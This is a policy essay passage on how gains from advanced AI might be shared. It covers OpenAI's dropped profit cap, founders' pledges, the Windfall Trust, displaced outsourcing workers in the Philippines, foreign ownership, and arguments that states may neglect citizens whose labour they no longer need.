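OpenAI's cap on investors' returns is the closest real case to a windfall clause. In 2019 OpenAI was a non-profit that needed billions of dollars for computing, so it set up a company that outsiders could invest in. It limited what each investor and employee could earn and promised everything above that to the non-profit (OpenAI, 2019). The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later rounds. In 2020 Sam Altman explained that if OpenAI succeeded, it might capture all the future value in the universe, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have" (quoted in Not For Private Gain, *An Open Letter*).

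The limits reportedly began to loosen before they disappeared. *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, an online post that cites The Information and The Economist, says they were due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that pace, a limit of 100 times would become about 620 times after ten years. The 20% rate is higher than the 18% annual growth of the whole economy in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation.

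In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the cap. Altman wrote in a letter published by OpenAI (2025) that the cap had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many such companies. OpenAI also had financial reasons. Altman told reporters that ordinary shares would make it easier to raise capital (Fortune, 2025). Investors in the last two rounds could reportedly demand $26.6 billion back if OpenAI did not shed its non-profit controls by certain dates, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*.

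The restructuring took effect that October, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received 26% of its shares, then worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

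Whether the foundation gained from the exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The table assumes that the old limits for all investors and employees totaled $1 trillion, and it leaves out the extra shares.

| Total that OpenAI ever pays its owners | Non-profit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
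| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement pays the non-profit more if OpenAI does moderately well, and much less if OpenAI earns profits large enough to have exceeded the cap. It also pays sooner. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, stressed in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the non-profit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". That is an advantage, since people could lose their wages years before any investor had earned a hundredfold return. But OpenAI gave up the non-profit's claim to profits above the cap in the same year that its chief executive was forecasting superintelligence, and the people who would have benefited from that claim had no vote.

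At the end of 2025 the foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion, and it had given away about $41 million that year (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*). That is roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held. Paying out 5% a year would come to $8.4 billion, or $31 per American adult. The holding has probably grown since, because investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), but even a foundation that headlines call the largest American charity could pay for only a tiny part of a basic income.

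### Founders' pledges and the Windfall Trust

Some founders have promised to give away much of their own wealth. People who sign the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett and Bill and Melinda Gates started, promise to donate more than half of their wealth, but nobody can enforce the promise. Altman signed in 2024. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth. The Founders Pledge, a separate scheme, legally commits entrepreneurs to donate a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares.

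A pledge covers only the wealth of the person who makes it. If founders owned 10% of a company worth $1.25 trillion and gave away 80% of their stake, they would donate $100 billion. Divided equally among American adults, that would be a single payment of about $370 each. Pension funds, venture capitalists and Microsoft would keep the other 90% of the company. The donors would also choose the causes, and might fund medical research or AI safety instead of rent for people who have lost their jobs. Pledges are a welcome addition to other policies, but households could not rely on them for income.

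Someone would have to distribute the money from windfall clauses. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible organisations, including a Windfall Trust, which Anna Yelizarova has since worked to establish. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes the plan as a fund that belongs to all of humanity and pays a basic income to the poorest people first, with the minimum income rising steadily as more money comes in. The organisation has been working on the legal questions, governance and method of payment. If it gave the $251 billion from the earlier example to the poorest 800 million people, each would receive over $300 a year, a large sum for someone living on $3 a day. The trust could do useful work with much less, but its income depends on whether companies sign clauses and then earn windfalls.

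### Shared profits or cheap AI

AI developers promise enormous profits that the public can share, and they also promise AI so cheap that everyone benefits directly. OpenAI's leaders speak of "intelligence too cheap to meter". *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (2026) treats that phrase as half of the industry's vision, alongside Anthropic's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Yet OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would depend on the returns from selling that intelligence.

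Suppose a piece of work is worth $100 to a customer and an AI can do it with computing that costs $10 to provide. That leaves $90 to share, and the split depends on who faces competition.

| Situation | Price | AI developer's profit | Chip and data-centre owners' profit | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer has no serious rival | $90 | $80 | 0 | $10 |
| Several similar developers, plenty of chips | $10 | 0 | 0 | $90 |
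| Several similar developers, too few chips | $70 | 0 | $60 | $30 |

A windfall clause signed by developers collects money only in the first situation. In the second, the customer gets nearly all the gain through lower prices. In the third, developers bid against each other for chips, and most of the gain goes to the chip owners. Landowners can also take some of the customer's gain, as in Song's model.

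Low prices and a national dividend funded by developers' profits can be compatible up to a point. If the cost of a piece of work falls from $10 to $1 and its price from $20 to $2, the profit on it falls from $10 to $1. But if customers then buy a hundred times as much, total profit is ten times higher. Developers can also charge a lot for their newest model while older ones become nearly free. But they can't fund the dividend from profits if they sell everything at cost.

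The market in late 2026 looks most like the third situation. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but it went from an operating profit to a loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Nvidia, meanwhile, earns more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses could be temporary, because companies often lose money while they grow quickly. If Anthropic kept a fifth of its revenue as profit, it would reach the schedule's first threshold with revenue about nine times as high as now. At its latest growth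 rate of 47% a quarter, that would take about a year and a half, although its growth is slowing.

Competition is the other reason for doubt. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. If customers switched as soon as a free model caught up, a developer would have about three months to earn back what it had spent. A model that cost $10 billion to develop and brought in $20 billion a year after running costs would recover half its development cost in that time. Graylin argues in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026) that the first laboratory to build AGI won't capture the tens of trillions of dollars it is seeking. Altman similarly cited the number of AGI companies as a reason for dropping the cap.

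Two things count against this view. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold while cheaper open-weight models were available, so customers pay for something beyond the test scores that Raschka compares. A three-month lead is also worth more when progress is fast. At the current growth rate of METR's time horizon, a model three months ahead can complete tasks nearly twice as long. If AI did most of the research that improves AI, a small lead could grow until one company had no serious rival. That company might stop selling its best model and use it to enter other industries, and its rivals' cheap models would no longer limit its profits. Bostrom's idea was meant for this kind of future.

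A windfall clause's revenue depends almost as much on how many companies share the profits as on how large the profits are. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, income from capital rises by an amount equal to a third of what GDP would otherwise have been, or about $11 trillion at today's GDP. If one company received the whole increase, the sample schedule would collect roughly $1.95 trillion, or about $7,200 per American adult. If ten companies shared it equally, each would stay just below the 20% band, and together they would pay $97 billion, or $360 per adult, even though workers would have lost just as much.

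This puts competition policy in conflict with windfall clauses. Nayebi finds that opening up a concentrated AI market may be fairer and more resilient but can shrink the profits available for sharing, unless the state finds other ways to claim them. He does not conclude that governments should protect monopolies, and they shouldn't. With tool AI, competition is clearly better, because people have wages and can buy more with them when prices are low. Under full automation, low prices help much less, because people without income can't pay even a low price.

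Defenders of the clause can reply that it costs nothing if no windfall arrives, and that in a competitive market customers will already have benefited. O'Keefe and colleagues never claimed that the clause would be enough on its own. The defenders' reply holds if there are many developers and plenty of chips, but not if chipmakers take the profits or dozens of companies each earn a little less than the threshold.

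A better clause would cover chipmakers and data-centre owners as well as developers, and apply a lower threshold to each. It could also depend on a company's market value, which O'Keefe and colleagues find promising because companies can't easily push their value down without angering shareholders. A clause based on market value could already apply to OpenAI, which investors value at more than a trillion dollars while it loses money. But it would be expensive from the first day, so a board could no longer defend it as a low-cost promise about an unlikely event.

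## Workers abroad and the bargaining power of people without wages

A windfall clause can send money to people in any country, but most other proposals cover only one country. Anthropic wrote its framework for the US government, Sanders's fund would pay Americans, and Plan A's dividend would go to American adults. These plans assume that the people who lose income live in the country that can tax AI. They also assume that the state will keep paying people after it stops needing their work.

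### Call centres in the Philippines

Many office workers in the Philippines answer phones, process insurance claims and keep accounts for foreign companies. *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026), by the outsourcing industry's trade association, IBPAP, reports 1.89 million workers in 2025 and revenue of $40.3 billion, about 8% of the country's GDP. North American clients buy 65–70% of the work.

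The Philippine outsourcing industry is still growing. Contact centres and related services added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and reached 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Manila Bulletin (2026) reports a forecast of 1.73 million for 2026. The economist Torsten Slok, quoted in Fortune, argues that AI would displace office workers in the Philippines and India first, yet unemployment has fallen in both countries since 2021, from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines. This is limited evidence against displacement, because the pandemic was still keeping people out of work in 2021 and outsourcing employs only about 4% of Filipino workers. If a tenth of those outsourcing workers lost their jobs, unemployment would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points.

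Other figures are less reassuring. The Philippine IT-BPM industry's workforce grew by about 8% in 2023, but its trade association expects growth of less than 3% this year. In July the association cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, citing AI and foreign competition. Its downside scenario is 1.85 million, fewer than the industry employs now, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). Worldwide, call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls in the earlier data, which begin in 2009.

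Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippines' share of the world's outsourcing workers rose from 15% in 2022 to 17% in 2025, so it may be winning work from other countries. Headcounts can also include people without work. Nearshore Americas reports that unions point to thousands of call centre workers on "floating status", employed but with nothing to do, though not every case involves AI. J.C. Punongbayan, writing in the Straits Times, thinks the lower target partly corrects an unrealistic one of 2.5 million, which would have required growth of 9.6% a year. He adds that industry totals cannot show how many more people firms would have hired without AI. So far, the evidence fits tool AI better than mass replacement.

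### Who would compensate a Filipino worker

If AI did replace these workers, most of the gain would go to a country other than their own. An American company pays its Philippine contractor about $20,100 a year for each contact centre worker. Suppose AI could do the same work for $3,000. The company would save $17,100. If it kept that as profit and paid the full 21% federal tax rate, the US Treasury would collect about $3,600 more. The Philippines would lose the $20,100, which had paid for the worker's wage, office rent and local taxes.

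When AI replaces an American clerk, the US government loses payroll and income tax, which gives it a reason to respond. But it can gain revenue if the clerk is in the Philippines.

The Philippine government would struggle to recover the money. Taxing companies where their customers live is one of the better defences against capital flight, but it favours countries with rich customers. A Philippine tax of this kind would apply to the AI that Filipinos buy, but not to the AI that answers American calls. The same rule would protect American revenue without helping the Filipino workers who used to answer those calls.

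American politics is also moving towards sharing less with workers abroad. The bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America bill and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission aim to discourage offshoring. Punongbayan warns that clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect. Such rules could also speed up automation by making human workers more expensive.

### When foreigners own the machines

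Foreign ownership reduces what a country can redistribute even if the machines stand on its own soil. Growiec and colleagues include this in their model by subtracting foreigners' share from the income that residents receive. With one ownership share for both capital and AI, their formula before taxes and transfers becomes

residents' income = wages + (1 − ζ) × income from capital and AI

ζ (zeta) is the share that foreigners own. Take a country with an output of 100, of which workers earn 60 and local owners 40. Automation then raises output to 150 and cuts wages to 15, which leaves 135 for the owners. The table assumes that foreign owners pay no local tax.

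| Share that foreigners own | Residents' total income | Revenue from a 50% tax on local owners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 68 |
| 37% | 100 | 43 |
| 50% | 83 | 34 |
| 90% | 29 | 7 |

If foreigners own more than about 37%, residents have less in total than before automation, even though the country produces 50% more. Sharing the income equally among residents could not make up the loss. Measured inequality might even fall, because the richest owners would live elsewhere.

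A government can tax foreign-owned robots and data centres inside its borders, so it could raise more than the table shows. But the AI that replaces a call centre in Manila can run in Virginia, where the Philippine government cannot tax it.

A country can instead buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway does through a fund that its oil revenue made possible. To replace the $40.3 billion that Philippine outsourcing earns annually, a fund paying out 5% a year would need about $806 billion, well over the country's annual GDP.

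### Sharing across borders

Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that the world would need a global basic income if machines could do all work. A modest version, paying $3 a day to the poorest 800 million people, would cost $876 billion a year, or only about 0.7% of world output. The United Nations has asked rich countries since 1970 to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, but only a handful do, and rich countries give about 0.3% on average.

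Unwillingness is therefore a bigger obstacle than cost to proposals for global sharing. Tax treaties are one route, but their recent record is discouraging. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits. In January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from its main rules, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

The Windfall Trust's plan to pay the poorest people first fits the problem best, but the trust has no money to distribute. In August, OpenAI gave it a grant for research, not transfers, to expand its working groups on economic policy in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and to start an international one. None of the regional groups covers Asia or Africa.

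Cheap AI is already available across borders without a treaty. A Filipino student can use a free model as a tutor, and a clinic can use one to check a diagnosis. Strong competition between AI developers may therefore do more for people in poor countries over the next few years than any promise to share profits. However, a call centre worker who loses their job still needs money for food and rent.

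Rich countries spend about a fifth of GDP on pensions, health care and benefits for their own residents, compared with 0.3% of their income on aid. Solidarity explains part of that gap. But residents also vote, work and pay taxes, while foreigners can do little to a government that ignores them. If automation left citizens with less to offer their government and less power to pressure it, the government might start to treat them more like foreigners.

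### Why states look after their citizens

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop this worry in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) present a broader version in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

1. Governments and companies invest in people partly because they get something back. Educated workers produce more and pay more tax, and discontented ones can strike, quit, vote or revolt.
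2. Governments have depended on citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped to spread public schooling and political rights, even under autocrats, as in South Korea and Taiwan.
3. AI could supply all of these. Machines would do the work, AI companies would pay the taxes, and surveillance systems and autonomous weapons would replace many police officers and soldiers.
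4. A government would then gain little from healthy, educated citizens and risk little by neglecting them.
5. Redistribution makes people more dependent. If wages disappear and the state pays everyone, the state has economic power over citizens, and they have much less over it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that, even if nobody is cruel, competition between companies and between states will push out anyone who keeps people in jobs that machines do better. Replacing soldiers is the most worrying case, because a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Drago and Laine give an older example of how weapons shape power. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, but iron armed whole populations, and economic inequality fell.

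The argument applies fully only under full automation. With tool AI, governments still need nearly everyone. Under partial automation, people who do essential work gain bargaining power, because a strike by nurses or power engineers would stop services that machines can't restart. People without wages benefit only if those workers use that power on their behalf.

Public budgets would start to change before then. If federal tax rates on labour and other income stayed the same, the share of federal revenue that doesn't come from labour would rise from about a quarter today to 38% in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030. Drago and Laine suggest watching for this kind of shift. In an average rich country, company taxes bring in 11.5% of government revenue, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

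### What happened in oil states

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its people. Such states are the closest precedent for a government that doesn't need its citizens' work, and their records vary greatly.

Drago and Laine borrow a comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the money. The comparison is a little unfair because Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began only in the 1990s, but by 2010 its government had been well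 funded for years.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat built welfare states, as most Gulf monarchies did, while rulers who felt safe did not. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) misses this when it lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among resource-rich states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Oil money lets a ruler choose whether to neglect citizens. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still lead to welfare states under advanced AI, as it did in Oman, because a government that could detect every plot and defend itself with drones would have less to fear.

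Norway is the important counterexample. When it found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and a critical press, and it saved the money for everyone. According to a 2019 study that Drago and Laine cite, most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. This is encouraging for the United States and Europe, but much less so for countries with weak institutions.

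Norway has not faced the full test, though, because its people still work and most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil. No country has yet remained a democracy for long while needing almost nothing from its citizens.

### Votes, constitutions and cheap transfers

The most obvious reason to doubt the pessimists is that people keep their vote when they lose their wage. Governments already pay many people who don't work, above all pensioners, and politicians are afraid to cut pensions. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Hall cites estimates that the president's party loses about one percentage point of the vote for each extra percentage point of unemployment. People also react when their neighbours lose work, so the political effect spreads well beyond the unemployed.

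Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while mattering less. Politicians might rely on AI to draft and explain laws, and AI owners could use their wealth to shape public opinion. That is possible, but it would take time, which voters could use to secure their income. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment commonly assume uninterrupted technological progress. A severe political backlash could interrupt it.

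Constitutions can help, but they may protect a fund without protecting the payments from it. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the state's oil fund, but not the yearly cheque. After the governor vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, the state's supreme court ruled that the payment needs an appropriation like any other spending. A constitutional right to a basic income would have to specify the payment, how it is linked to the economy and who could sue if it didn't arrive.

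Low cost has not been enough to make rulers generous in the past. Equatorial Guinea could have afforded to save many more children, and rich countries could easily meet the aid target. This weakens the most optimistic reply, that generosity will cost almost nothing. At the growth rate in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation, $12,000 for each American adult would take 0.4% of GDP after twenty years, so even slightly generous rulers could afford it. Drago and Laine add that a country might fear falling behind its rivals if it spent money on citizens while they spent it on machines.

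Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions change slowly, so a welfare state could outlive the conditions that created it. They expect incentives to outweigh this inertia in the long run, but that could take generations, and a lot depends on what people secure in the meantime.

### Contracts written by companies

Hall argues that the people a social contract affects have to win it for themselves. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from sit-down strikes, the populist senator Huey Long and a mass movement for old-age pensions. Britain built its welfare state after a war that had mobilised the whole population. On this view, a plan from OpenAI or Anthropic is like a settlement offer made before the other side has hired a lawyer. People may take it and ask for more, but they won't regard it as binding.

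The history supports Hall, but it also raises a problem for his advice to hold off on redistribution until the job losses are clearer. Sit-down strikes worked because the factories couldn't run without the strikers. If workers wait until AI has taken their jobs, they will have a much stronger reason to bargain but much less leverage. Employers still need them now, but few people see AI as a pressing issue. At most 1% of respondents in a spring 2026 Fox News poll named it as the country's most important one. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* accordingly urges governments to pass token taxes before they lose the incentive to do so.

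Hall's proposal that companies commit in advance is a reasonable compromise, as long as the commitment is written into law and the trigger also counts people who have stopped looking for work.

OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. When it announced its policy grants in August, it wrote that these choices "should not be made by technology companies alone", and it invited researchers to challenge its assumptions. But it still chose which researchers to pay. That doesn't invalidate their work, but the work would carry more weight with the people affected if a union or a parliament had chosen the researchers.

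The companies' lobbying is a better guide to their intentions than their papers. Besides fighting California's SB 1047, OpenAI pushed to weaken oversight provisions in the European Union's AI Act, according to Salvaggio. He adds that the risk-management rules in SB 1047 resembled those Altman had recommended to Congress. In its April paper, OpenAI also calls for structured ways for the public to influence how AI systems behave. Salvaggio points out that the company could set these up itself without waiting for a law.

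These examples concern safety rules, so they don't prove that the companies would fight redistribution. But OpenAI has already dropped the cap on its investors' returns, and Altman rejected a 50% public stake. Better evidence will come when a legislature votes on a specific tax the companies would have to pay.

### Designs that need the least goodwill

A policy is safer if its payments continue without anyone in power having to act. The table compares designs by what it would take to stop the payments.

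| Design | How the money arrives | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company decides to pay | A change of mind, unless a court enforces the promise |
| Basic income in the yearly budget | Legislators vote for it every year | Legislators failing to act |
| Basic income under a permanent law, linked to capital income | Automatically, like American state pensions | A new law, which every voter would notice |
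| Public fund with a constitutional payout rule | Automatically | A constitutional amendment, or a court that reads the rule narrowly |
| Shares that each citizen owns and cannot sell | As dividends, the same per share for every owner | Seizing or diluting every citizen's property |

Personal shares depend least on continued goodwill, particularly if they carry the same dividend rights as the founders' shares, although property rights are only as strong as the courts that enforce them. A permanent basic income is a sensible complement because it doesn't depend on dividends. Both are much easier to win while workers can still strike.

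Kulveit and colleagues are as concerned about power as about money, so income alone would not address their concerns. They want governments to track how much of the economy and its decisions AI controls, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop humans from gradually losing influence. Their argument implies that the police, the army and the courts should keep employing people even when machines are cheaper, so that someone could still refuse orders. Most economic proposals leave this out.

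People abroad would have weaker protection under any of these designs, because they would depend on the courts and voters of a country where they cannot vote. Shares held by their own government, or by an international fund, would be safer than a yearly promise of aid. Foreign governments could still freeze them, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. Spreading the shares across companies in several countries would reduce that risk, but most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China.
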